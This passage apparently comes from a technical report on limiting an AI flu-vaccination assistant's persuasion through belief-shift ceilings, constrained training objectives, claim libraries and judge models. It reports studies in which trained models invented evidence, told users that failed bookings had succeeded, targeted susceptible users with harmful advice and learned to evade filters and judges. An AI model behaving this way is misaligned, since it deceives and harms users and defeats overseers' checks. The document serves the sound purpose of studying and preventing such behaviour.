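Choosing *B* is difficult. If the limit were 20 points, the assistant would exceed it by raising a woman's estimate of the vaccine's effect from 10 flu cases prevented in every 100 to 40, the figure the evidence supports (all figures here are illustrative).

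| Baseline | Value of *B* | Her shift | Within the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her answer before the exchange | 10 | 30 | No |
| What she would have answered by then without the assistant | 15 | 25 | No |
| What she would have answered after reading a neutral leaflet | 35 | 5 | Yes |
| What the evidence supports | 40 | 0 | Yes |

Each baseline implies a different view of what the assistant should leave alone. Using her earlier answer protects whatever she believed then, including mistakes. Using what she would have believed without the assistant includes the influence of newspapers and rumours, so it is less neutral than it sounds. If a false story about the vaccine were spreading that month, the story's effect would count as natural and the assistant's correction as interference.

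The service also cannot observe what one person would have believed without talking to the assistant. It can estimate this for a group by delaying contact with a random tenth of people for a few weeks and asking them the same question while they wait. It can estimate the leaflet baseline the same way, using a random group that reads the leaflet instead of talking to the assistant.

### Averages and individuals

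The average shift in belief is easier to estimate than an individual's, but a ceiling on the average doesn't protect individuals from large shifts. When Costello and colleagues' chatbot argued against conspiracy theories, belief fell by 12 points on average, but 16% of people moved by 40 points or more. The chatbot would have met a 15-point ceiling on the average. That 16% accounted for more than half of the average shift, and everyone else moved by less than seven points on average.

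Political persuasion also affects some people much more than others. The most persuasive combinations in *Levers* moved people by 15.9 points overall and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. In the later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI.

A ceiling for each person would block large shifts, but those in the conspiracy experiment were mostly towards the truth. A ceiling of 20 points from the starting answer would prevent the assistant from fully correcting the woman who began at 10, and the more mistaken someone was, the more of the correction it would block.

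This is a good argument against capping all belief change on questions that evidence can answer, where the service should instead limit movement away from the evidence. The argument is much weaker for questions with no correct answer, such as whether a vaccination is worth an afternoon or which party deserves a vote, because a cap there doesn't block a correction.

Very large shifts deserve attention even when they go in the right direction. A 40-point change after a short exchange may come from good evidence or from pressure, and a person can often tell which by reading the transcript, but not from the before and after scores alone.

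### An intensity clause for the flu assistant

The service could adopt the following ceilings. All the numbers are illustrative.

1. *Contacts.* The assistant starts at most three conversations per winter, at least two weeks apart and between 9 a.m. and 7 p.m. It never chooses a time because of someone's mood. People may ask for more reminders.
2. *Claims.* A message contains at most 60 words and two claims in favour of vaccination, and a conversation contains at most eight such claims. Side effects, limitations and alternatives do not count towards these limits, and the assistant may exceed them to answer a direct question.
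3. *Requests.* The assistant asks someone to book at most twice in a conversation.
4. *Personal data.* The assistant can read only a person's age, medical reason for eligibility, past appointments and current conversation.
5. *Belief shift.* In each monthly sample, at most 5% of people may end up more than 15 points further from the evidence than they started. A member of staff reads every sampled conversation in which someone's answer moved by 40 points or more.

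Under item 5, the woman who moves from 10 to 40 raises no concern. If an exaggerated account had moved her to 90, her error would have grown from 30 points to 50, so she would count towards the 5% and somebody would read the conversation. Some people will drift that far without any contact, because they guess or change their minds, so the service should subtract the share who do so in the group it contacts late.

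Item 2 will probably weaken the assistant, as the limits on length and speed did in the experiment with debaters. This may be acceptable for a health service, since anyone who wants more information can ask for it. Under item 3, the service will lose some bookings from people who would have agreed at the third request.

The research does not show that three contacts, eight claims or two requests are the right limits. The service should set its limits before it learns which ones reduce bookings the most, and its doctors should approve any later increase. If the team responsible for bookings could raise a limit whenever the system reached it, the limits would soon stop restraining the system.

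## Choosing where each limit acts: before, during or after optimisation

The flu service now has clauses on truth, exaggeration, fear and intensity, but it must still decide when each one applies. Before training, it can restrict what the assistant may send; during training, it can penalise violations; after training, it can check the model's messages. The same rule may be effective at one stage and have little effect at another.

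### Three ways to write a limit into training

Write *x* for a person's situation, including everything they have told the assistant, and *y* for a message it could send. Let *S* be how much the message persuades, measured by belief shift or bookings, and *V* the number of times it breaks a rule. A *policy* is the assistant's way of choosing messages, which gives each possible *y* a probability for each *x*. E[ ] stands for the average over all the people the assistant talks to and all the messages its policy picks. Training then looks for the policy that does best on one of three objectives:

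- *Permitted messages only:* maximise E[*S*] over policies that never send a message with *V* > 0.
- *A bound on violations:* maximise E[*S*] subject to E[*V*] ≤ *k*, where *k* is the average number of violations per message that the operator will tolerate.
- *A penalty:* maximise E[*S* − λ*V*], where λ (lambda) is the deduction for each violation.

Only the permitted-messages design places a hard constraint on every message. Under a penalty, the assistant can still violate a limit when the gain in persuasion outweighs the penalty. A bound allows a limited amount of violation, which the assistant can concentrate where it persuades most.

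All three designs need somebody to turn written rules into *V*. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose learning the measure from examples of good and bad behaviour before the main training. This might suit rules that are easier to illustrate than to define, such as the rule on proportionate language about danger. However, their main test was a simple text-based navigation task, which is very different from a conversation with a worried patient.

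### Two messages, three designs

Suppose the assistant can send either of two messages (all figures are illustrative). Message A shifts belief by 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 and contains two violations. Message B shifts it by 0.50 and contains none.

With a penalty, A scores 0.80 − 2λ and B scores 0.50, so training favours A when λ is below 0.15.

If the detector misses half the violations, A loses only λ on average, so the break-even penalty rises to 0.30. An operator who chose 0.20 to be on the safe side would be training the assistant to send A. In general, if the detector catches a share *q* of violations, the break-even penalty is

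(*S*ᴀ − *S*ʙ) / (*q* × *V*ᴀ).

For a detector that catches one violation in ten, this is 1.5, which is more than the largest possible shift in belief.

A filter that removes forbidden messages before training compares them does not depend on a penalty. It removes A, however persuasive A is, but only if it detects at least one of A's violations. If it has an even chance of detecting each one, it removes A three times in four. The rest of the time, A keeps its full score of 0.80 and is selected.

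With a bound of *k* = 0.5, the best policy sends A to a quarter of people and B to everyone else. Violations then average 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, exactly the limit, and the average belief shift is 0.575.

| Design | Detector catches every violation | Detector misses half |
|---|---|---|
| Filter first | Everyone gets B | A gets through one time in four |
| Bound of 0.5 | A quarter of people get A | Half of people get A |
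| Penalty of 0.20 | Everyone gets B | Everyone gets A |
| Penalty of 0.10 | Everyone gets A | Everyone gets A |

### Penalties that adjust and penalties that stay fixed

Operators rarely know the right λ in advance, because they don't know how much a violation will gain. *Lagrangian methods*, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, let training find it. The operator chooses the bound *k*, and training maximises

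E[*S*] − λ(E[*V*] − *k*).

After each round of training, the program measures the violations, then raises λ if their average is above *k* and lowers it if the average is below *k*. Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a 2023 method for making language models helpful without being harmful, works this way. One model scores how helpful a reply is, and another gives it a *cost* for harm. This cost takes the place of *V*.

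The two messages show a weakness of this approach. When λ is below 0.15, everyone gets A, so violations average two per message and λ rises. Once λ passes 0.15, everyone gets B, so violations stop and λ falls. The policy can alternate between them and still meet the bound on average over the whole run. But the service has to release one version of the assistant, and that version might send A to everyone.

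Real models change more gradually than this. Still, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, make much the same criticism. They point out that the Lagrangian guarantee holds only on average across training, and that averaging the successive versions of a large model isn't possible. Their alternative keeps λ fixed and charges only for the excess over the bound:

E[*S*] − λ × max(E[*V*] − *k*, 0).

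With *k* = 0.5 and any λ above 0.15, the best policy now sends A to exactly a quarter of people. Sending it to fewer would leave some permitted violations unused, and sending it to more would lose more than it gained.

Pandit and colleagues also prove how large λ has to be. Let *R* be the largest possible reward and ε (epsilon) the largest acceptable excess over the bound. If λ is at least *R*/ε, the best policy exceeds the bound by no more than ε and persuades at least as well as any policy that obeys it. This is because the penalty for a larger excess would be greater than *R*, the highest reward any message can get. If the largest belief shift is 1 and the service accepts an excess of 0.01 violations per message, λ must be at least 100. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, but the assistant's reward is negative when it moves people the wrong way, so the service should double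 that figure.

Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate penalty, λ, by experiment. A fixed λ of 30 kept every reply on the safe side of their cost model's threshold but made many harmless replies less helpful. An adjustable λ between 3 and 10 left many replies to malicious requests unsafe.

The theorem describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. Safe RLHF also gives no assurance of how likely the finished model is to meet its bound. To address this, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses a method that provides a probabilistic guarantee.

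### Safe on average

Even a perfect guarantee about an average permits single violations, such as message A, which a quarter of people received. The problem is worse if very safe messages can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In Safe RLHF, a reply counts as unsafe if its cost is above zero, but very safe replies have negative costs. If one reply has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second reply is unsafe.

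Peng and colleagues found the same pattern in two models trained with Safe RLHF. The models' average costs were −12.5 and −6.9, well within the limit, but 9% and 23% of their replies, respectively, were unsafe. In a flu service with a limit on average cost, a hundred honest reminders could offset one lie to a transplant patient.

The remedy is to treat every negative cost as zero before averaging. The two replies above then average 2.5, which breaks the limit. When Peng and colleagues trained the same starting models this way, the shares of unsafe replies fell to 4% and 9%, as measured by the same kind of cost model that guided the training. GPT-4, judging replies to a partly different set of prompts, rated 28% and 31% of them unsafe, so the measured improvement depended a good deal on which model judged the replies.

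The flu service can avoid compensation by counting violations, because a count can't fall below zero. A bound of *k* = 0 then forbids every detected violation. With any higher bound, somebody will receive a message that breaks the rules.

### What the service can settle before training

Some limits don't need a price or a bound, because the operator can take the choice away from the model.

| Measure | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
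|---|---|---|
| Approved claim library | The facts and their wording | Which facts appear together |
| Closed evidence set | The documents the assistant may use | How it words what it finds there |
| Check against records | Stock, prices and free appointments | Whether the number is a good reason to act |
| Reviewed templates | Everything except a few blanks | Who gets which message, and in what order |
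| Excluded training data | What the model reads about human weaknesses | What it works out for itself |
| Path-specific objective | Which ways of winning a booking earn a reward | Side effects on the person |

An *approved claim library* holds the wording, scope, evidence and qualifying facts that the earlier clauses require for each claim. Each entry would also name the doctor who approved it and give a review date. The library would also help a business comply with US advertising law. The assistant chooses an entry and ordinary software inserts the text, so the model can't strengthen the claim within that sentence. The model could still write "so you can stop worrying" in the next one, so the service would also need to restrict the text around the claims.

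A *closed evidence set* is looser. The assistant writes its own sentences but may use only a fixed collection of documents, and it must say so when they don't contain the answer. This lets it handle questions nobody anticipated, but it can still exaggerate. Singha Roy and colleagues tested research agents that overstated some conclusions even when they had the full documents and instructions to match the evidence.

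Claims about scarcity and price need current records. The service could approve the sentence "There are [number] appointments free in the next seven days" and have software fill in the number from the booking system when the message is sent. If the booking system is unavailable, the software leaves the sentence out. A shop could handle "half price" the same way, using its price history.

*Reviewed templates* fix nearly the whole message in advance, so they are easy to audit but can't be adapted to what someone has just said. Agrawal reports that notifications written by language models got 8 to 14.5% more clicks than fixed templates, but only 1 to 2.5% more than well-developed templates with personal details filled in. These results come from different companies and aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a service with good templates loses little by keeping them for its first message.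 Agrawal also reports that clicks on templates typically fall by 15 to 25% over 30 days as people get used to them, which matters for a shopping app but hardly at all for a service that sends three messages per winter.

### A trial with 128 prewritten texts

In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) tested a combination of prewritten messages and reinforcement learning on people with type 2 diabetes at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They wrote 128 texts encouraging patients to take their tablets. The texts varied in five ways, including whether they described good or bad consequences, reported how many days the patient had recently taken the tablets, or mentioned loved ones.

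Each day an algorithm chose which of these features a patient's text should have, and the system picked a matching text at random. Electronic pill bottles recorded whether the patient opened them, and the algorithm's reward was the share of doses taken. The algorithm could learn which features worked for each patient, but it couldn't write the texts itself.

Over six months, the 29 patients who received the texts took 74.3% of their doses, compared with 67.7% for the 31 who didn't. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was 13.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 27.1. The trial was small, and it couldn't show that the learning helped, because no group received the same texts without it. It does suggest that a texting programme can optimise within a closed library and still achieve a worthwhile result.

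The algorithm at first favoured texts about the bad consequences of missing tablets, then moved towards neutral and positive ones, though nothing in the library guaranteed this shift. Patients took their tablets most reliably when negative texts, or texts reporting their recent record, arrived two days running, so an algorithm might have sent some patients a long series of warnings. A doctor who had approved each text separately would not have approved that series. A library therefore needs limits on order and repetition as well as wording.

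### Withholding knowledge of human weaknesses

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (2025), the law professor Martin Skladany proposes intervening much earlier, when developers collect a model's training data. He wants lawmakers to require developers to exclude research on behavioural economics and neuroscience, including work on loss aversion, herd behaviour, anchoring and the effects of time pressure on decisions. He calls such exclusions "datarails".

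He mainly argues that developers can't anticipate every trick for getting round a limit on outputs, but they can inspect a data set before using it. He proposes that they document what they removed and disclose random samples for inspection. Governments could also try to extract the forbidden knowledge from finished models and pay outsiders who succeed.

Excluding material from training data makes most sense for specialised knowledge that a model could not easily reconstruct, such as how to build a weapon. Knowledge of human weaknesses is harder to exclude because ordinary writing is full of it. Even without psychology journals, the training data would contain many examples of guilt and flattery in novels, advertisements and family quarrels. Skladany accepts that AI might rediscover the weaknesses this way, but thinks developers should still try to exclude this knowledge.

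Reinforcement learning could find persuasive tactics by trial and error. The algorithm in the diabetes trial learned from pill-bottle data which text messages worked, though people who knew behavioural science had written them. Psychological knowledge may not be what makes current models persuasive. The Decoder summarised the research behind *Levers* as "information overload beats psychology", and Sabour and colleagues found that giving a model a catalogue of psychological tactics added little to the effect of giving it a hidden goal.

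The ban would also have drawbacks. A judge model needs information about guilt trips to recognise them, and an assistant with no information about fear of needles can't offer much help with it. Skladany would allow exceptions for medical and public health research, with specialised educational tools kept separate from other AI systems. The flu assistant might qualify if the exceptions extended to health services. Either way, the service is buying a finished model, so it can't make this choice itself.

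### Removing the reward for frightening people

An operator that trains its own assistant does control the reward. The earlier discussion of incentives described how a message can frighten a user into making a booking, which then produces reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how to train a system without rewarding it for effects that occur through such a path.

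They call part of the world *delicate* if designers can't easily say what state it should be in and deliberate influence could easily do harm there. Political beliefs are one of their examples, and a patient's fear would be another. Their method rewards an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. Write *Z*(*y*₀) for the fear someone would have felt after a default message *y*₀. The reward for message *y* is then

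*S*(*y*, *Z*(*y*₀)),

which is how well *y* would have worked if the person had been only as afraid as the default message would have made them.

Suppose a plain reminder leaves people's fear at 2 out of 10 and gets 10% of them to book, while a frightening version raises their fear to 7 and gets 16% to book (illustrative figures). Ordinary training rewards the frightening version more. A path-specific objective scores that version by the share of people who would have booked after reading it if their fear had stayed at 2. If that share is 10%, the frightening version scores no higher than the plain reminder.

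Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short route earns 10, but a person blocks the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route.

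Removing the incentive doesn't remove every effect. In a simulated recommender system, the method slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, even with random recommendations, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that it is unlikely to come to harm by accident. An anxious patient's fear is not stable, so the assistant could alarm her with no incentive to do so, and the rules on wording would still be necessary.

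The service would also have to estimate what people would have done if they had been less afraid, which nobody can observe directly. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single step, so estimating them over a long conversation would require a simulation or further assumptions.

The hardest choice is which paths to cut. Honest persuasion and exaggeration both lead to bookings by changing what people believe, so cutting the path from message to belief to booking would remove the reward for giving people good reasons. If the path is left open, the system is still rewarded for bookings that result from false beliefs. The flu service could therefore use the method to limit appeals to fear and guilt, but it would need other limits to keep its messages truthful.

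### Where early limits fall short

The list of permitted messages works for 128 texts because people can read them all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 60-word message could take 10²⁴⁰ forms. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones for people to review. For free text, the operator has to replace the list with a detector. Peng and colleagues call finding a model that is safe on every reply "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)", partly because training would have to search an enormous number of possible replies using a cost score that has no simple formula.

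A library of claims doesn't fully solve this, because the service can't approve in advance every impression that approved facts might leave when combined. The earlier message about 1,200 hospital patients and none among the newly vaccinated used two correct figures to create a false impression. If the library has 40 claims, doctors could review all 780 possible pairs, though this would be tedious. But the intensity clause allows eight favourable claims in a conversation, and there are about 77 million ways to choose eight claims from 40, even ignoring their order.

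Training can also teach the model to evade the filter. If a blocked message earns no reward, training reinforces whatever gets through, whether it is more honest or merely worded differently. An assistant trained with a filter that looks for "guarantee" might learn to write "you can forget about flu this year". In the example with two messages, the filter missed both violations a quarter of the time. If training tries ten wordings of message A, and the filter's mistakes are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one gets through, and training will then make that wording more common.

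Better detectors make this harder but don't rule it out. Pandit and colleagues trained theirs to judge the meaning of a reply because the cost model in Safe RLHF reacted to alarming words, and had marked one reply unsafe for advising someone to call a locksmith. The new detector approved 898 of 1,000 replies from a model trained against it, but human reviewers judged 56 of those 898 (about 6%) unsafe.

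### What is lost by waiting until afterwards

The service could instead train the assistant on bookings alone and block bad messages when it tries to send them. This is the simplest arrangement to set up, and the assistant can't have learned to evade a filter that played no part in its training.

But outcome-only training may have taught the assistant to rely on violations. Suppose 2% of its messages break a rule before training and 60% do so afterwards, and the filter misses one in ten of these (illustrative figures). The share of the assistant's messages that break a rule and still reach people then rises from 0.2% to 6%. After training, the filter also blocks 54% of the assistant's messages. If the service replaces those with standard text, it loses much of what the training gained.

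Choosing among several drafts wastes less. Pandit and colleagues describe a method in which the model drafts several replies, ten in their tests, and software sends the one that scores best after a penalty for excess cost. If at least one draft is safe and the penalty is large enough, the measured cost of the chosen reply can exceed the limit only slightly. Unlike the guarantee for training, this one applies to each reply. But it depends on the cost model being right, and their analysis shows that the harm from the cost model's errors can grow with the number of drafts, because the software has more chances to pick a draft that the cost model has misjudged.

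Transcript review comes later still, after people have read the messages. By then, the transplant patient who believed a promise of complete protection may already have stopped avoiding people with flu. But some of the flu service's limits depend on what readers conclude, which nobody can check in advance for every conversation. It would be sensible to apply each limit at the stage that suits it.

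| Limit | Where it should act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts, sending times, message length and access to personal data | Ordinary software outside the model | The checks are exact, and training can't change them |
| Facts about flu and the vaccine | Claim library, before training | Doctors can check each entry once |
| Number of free appointments | Booking system, at the moment of sending | The number keeps changing |
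| Pressure through fear or guilt | Reviewed wording and the reward, then a judge model on every message | No single check recognises it reliably |
| Overall impression and belief shift | Samples of real conversations, afterwards | They depend on what readers come to believe |

If a service uses a judge model in training, it should use a different one to check the finished assistant. The assistant will have had thousands of chances to learn what the first judge misses, and a second judge that misses the same things would approve the same messages.

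## Training a persuasive model without losing the limits

Several research groups have trained models to persuade and then measured which rules the models broke. Wei and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments, using their list of 42 persuasion tactics, 11 of them forbidden. They tried most of the remedies a flu service might consider, but they tested persuasion on another language model rather than a patient.

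### A prosecutor rewarded for the juror's belief

The cases were tried at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. One language model plays the prosecutor and gets a numbered list of the evidence. A larger model plays the juror and sees only what the prosecutor presents. The prosecutor makes three arguments, and after each one the juror reports a probability of guilt from 0 to 1. Because the list contains all the evidence in the case, a checker can tell when the prosecutor invents evidence.

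Wei and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B (4 and 8 billion parameters), on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100. The reward was the rise in the juror's estimated probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. A neutral juror started at 0.5, and a stubborn one, instructed to discount weak arguments, started at 0.1. The prosecutor's instructions included "Be honest about what you present", but the reward did not depend on honesty.

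With the stubborn juror, training raised the average belief shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The maximum possible shift was 0.90, so both models ended up close to certain conviction, whatever the evidence. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. A more sceptical audience led to more fabrication. The smaller model invented evidence in 73% of trials after training with the neutral juror and in nearly all of them after training with the stubborn one.

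In one case from before 1913, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained model told the juror about a handwritten note and "a public-house surveillance video". Neither was in the evidence, and surveillance video did not yet exist. The model also said that only one defendant could get into the room where the clothes were found, although the key was on the outside of the door.

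The models also fabricated more in conversations they had not trained on, in which they sold a house or gave nutrition advice. The larger model's fabricated claims more than doubled in those conversations.

### Why fabrication paid

To find out which tactics the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 transcripts. Some cases are easier to win, and some combinations of model and instructions are more persuasive, so they first subtracted both effects. They then correlated each tactic with the juror's final belief. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to conclude had some of the strongest correlations. But logical argument and anchoring (setting an early reference point) also correlated with larger shifts. Honest tactics could therefore have earned a high reward too, but nothing in the reward steered the models towards them.

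Fabrication was probably more effective on the juror than it would be on people, because the juror's instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. A human juror might have asked to see the video. But the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations hardly noticed inaccurate claims, so a patient texting about flu might not be much harder to fool than the juror.

Some of the fabrications seem to have been mistakes rather than lies. The researchers collected invented claims from the start, middle and end of training, then asked the models whether each was a true fact about the case. Claims invented later in training were cruder and easier to recognise, but models with more training accepted invented claims as true more often. They also did worse when they were still in the prosecutor role. A flu service therefore can't rely on its assistant to check its own writing.

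### Competing for customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for the same problem in more commercial settings. They had two models write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories, and instructed them to stay truthful. For each item, 20 simulated people chose between two messages. The researchers then trained the models on the winning messages. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict what the simulated people had thought of each message.

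A judge model checked the messages for problems before and after training. The table shows the results of the second method.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| False election claims | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
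| False claims in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten figures rose, most of them only slightly. El and Zou summarise the sales result as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The flu assistant's exaggeration clause forbids giving a relative increase like this without the absolute one. The two figures also come from different training methods, and the 14% is weakly supported. The judge model checked the same 1,024 pitches three times. It flagged 18, 26 and 26 of them before training and 28, 26 and 26 afterwards, so nearly all of the increase comes from one low count. The rise in Qwen's false social media claims is much better supported, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49 in every check.

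The researchers repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described only by age, income and similar facts. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but on average false election claims did not change and harmful encouragement fell slightly. The gain in persuasion also held with human readers, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons.

These effects are far smaller than those in the Old Bailey trials. One likely reason is that the training was less intensive, with a single pass over winning messages instead of 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. A sales pitch also competes with one other pitch, whereas the prosecutor had to persuade a juror who had been almost sure the defendant was innocent. Together, the two studies suggest that training for persuasion tends to increase dishonesty, though how much depends heavily on the set-up.

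### Learning whom to mislead

An operator might prefer to train on customer satisfaction. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A second model played the users and rated each conversation. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process.

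In one setting, the chatbot was supposed to book flights, hotels, restaurants or events, but the booking tool always returned an error that users couldn't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. A flu assistant trained on patients' ratings could learn to do the same whenever the booking system was down, and patients would find out at the clinic that they had no appointment.

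In another setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling or drug use. When only 2% of them rewarded encouragement of these habits, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else sensible advice. In a version where half the users were susceptible, the only difference in their profiles was a preference for red over blue, and the chatbot still learned to tell them apart. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

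Nobody knows how many real users give ratings like these, and real booking systems don't fail every time. The targeting still matters to the flu service, because if the assistant misled only the most anxious patients, the service's average violation rate would hardly change.

### Instructions and good examples

The easiest remedy is to tell the model which tactics are forbidden. Wei and colleagues added definitions of all 42 tactics to the prosecutor's instructions. For a stronger effect, they also fine-tuned the models on 614 transcripts with no forbidden tactics before starting reinforcement learning. One set of transcripts came from the model itself and another from GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable model. The table shows how much each step reduced the number of different forbidden tactics per trial before reinforcement learning.

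| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Written guidance | −6% | −14% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean transcripts | −19% | −27% |
| Guidance and clean transcripts from GPT-5.4-mini | −45% | −16% |

The improvement wore off quickly once the researchers trained these models on belief shift alone. The models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others, but they also drifted back towards forbidden tactics. In some transcripts, the model listed the prohibited tactics in its reasoning and then used them in its argument.

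Instructions to be truthful also failed to prevent the increases that El and Zou found. Williams and colleagues mixed general safety examples into the training data, but these did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. The examples improved the models' scores on standard safety tests, which could give an operator false confidence.

Training on clean examples seems to work better if no outcome-only training follows. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, fine-tuned a model on a filtered set of dialogues in which a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house. The model misled buyers much less than before and was just as successful at the task. This is an attractive option for a flu service, which could train its assistant to imitate conversations its nurses have approved,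 with no further training.

### Penalties during training

If the service does train on bookings, it has to put its limits into the reward. Wei and colleagues deducted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic that a judge model found, and trained for 200 rounds.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden tactics, penalty and guidance | −57% | −55% |
| Forbidden tactics, with GPT-5.4-mini's transcripts as well | −72% | −60% |
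| Belief shift, penalty and guidance | +27% | +26% |
| Belief shift, with GPT-5.4-mini's transcripts as well | +31% | +49% |

The penalty kept working throughout training, unlike guidance and examples alone, but it also made the models considerably less persuasive. Without limits, training had raised the belief shift by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. The clean transcripts restored part of the lost persuasiveness, perhaps because they contained honest arguments that the models would not have found by themselves. With both the penalty and the transcripts, the small models balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

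The penalty reduced coercive tactics more than distortive ones such as inventing evidence. This may be partly because the judge model recorded only whether each tactic appeared in a trial, so a prosecutor that had invented one witness could invent five more without increasing its penalty. The flu service should penalize each false claim separately.

The true improvement may also have been smaller than the measured one. The same judge model set the penalties and measured the results, so the prosecutor may partly have learned what this judge misses. People who checked 30 transcripts agreed with 95% of the judge's verdicts, but they saw those verdicts instead of reaching their own, and none of the transcripts came from the end of the penalised training. The measure also covers only the 11 forbidden tactics. If the models switched to guilt or time pressure, which are allowed, the count would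 fall without the persuasion becoming much fairer.

Williams and colleagues saw a switch of this kind. They had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations, so that the chatbot never trained on them as good examples. They tried four versions:

- a general instruction to look for harm
- a written set of principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto above 2
- a version that used the vetoed conversations as bad examples.

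Each version helped in some settings, and none was clearly the best. In the booking task, the veto could stop the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge allowed this, even though its instructions included the facts that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive. In the therapy setting, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned from the remaining borderline ones to give harmful advice.

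The two studies differ on how well a judge model can enforce limits during training, probably largely because the judges had different tasks. The judge model in the Old Bailey study could compare each claim with a list of evidence, while the one in the booking study had to decide whether a remark about the weather was sincere. The flu service can give its judge a list of approved claims, so its results should be closer to the Old Bailey study's for false statements, but not for subtle pressure.

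### Rewarding accurate beliefs

An operator can reward the model according to what the listener ends up believing, rather than penalise particular tactics. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with the house seller. The house may or may not have each of five features, such as a garage or a garden. A language model estimates the buyer's belief about each feature before and after the conversation. Their measure, *belief misalignment*, is the increase in the buyer's total error divided by the number of messages the seller sends. Apart from that division, it is the flu service's reward for a well-informed listener with the sign reversed, so it can detect paltering as well as lies. It also matched human judgement better than the alternatives. Across 60 dialogues, its correlation with people's ratings of deceptiveness was 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

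The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B in several ways. The table gives the main results on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version of the model | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning for success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Reinforcement learning for success and less deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
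| Reinforcement learning for less deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues emphasise the last row, where deception fell by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned model "without significant sacrifice to task performance". But success fell from 0.53 to 0.40, a drop of about a quarter, which would probably be significant in sales. The version trained only for success did just as badly at the task, so the loss may have come from the training method rather than from rewarding honesty. That version's poor performance also means that the experiment never produced a strongly optimised persuader like the Old Bailey prosecutor, so it can't show whether rewarding accurate beliefs would restrain one.

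Teaching a model to recognise falsehoods is not enough to keep it within the limits. Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutors extra training in telling real evidence from invented evidence. The true and false items were similar in length and style, so the models couldn't rely on superficial clues. The prosecutors became almost perfect at the test but used about as many forbidden tactics as before. Penalising models through the reward did improve their behaviour, even though they didn't get much better at spotting fabrications.

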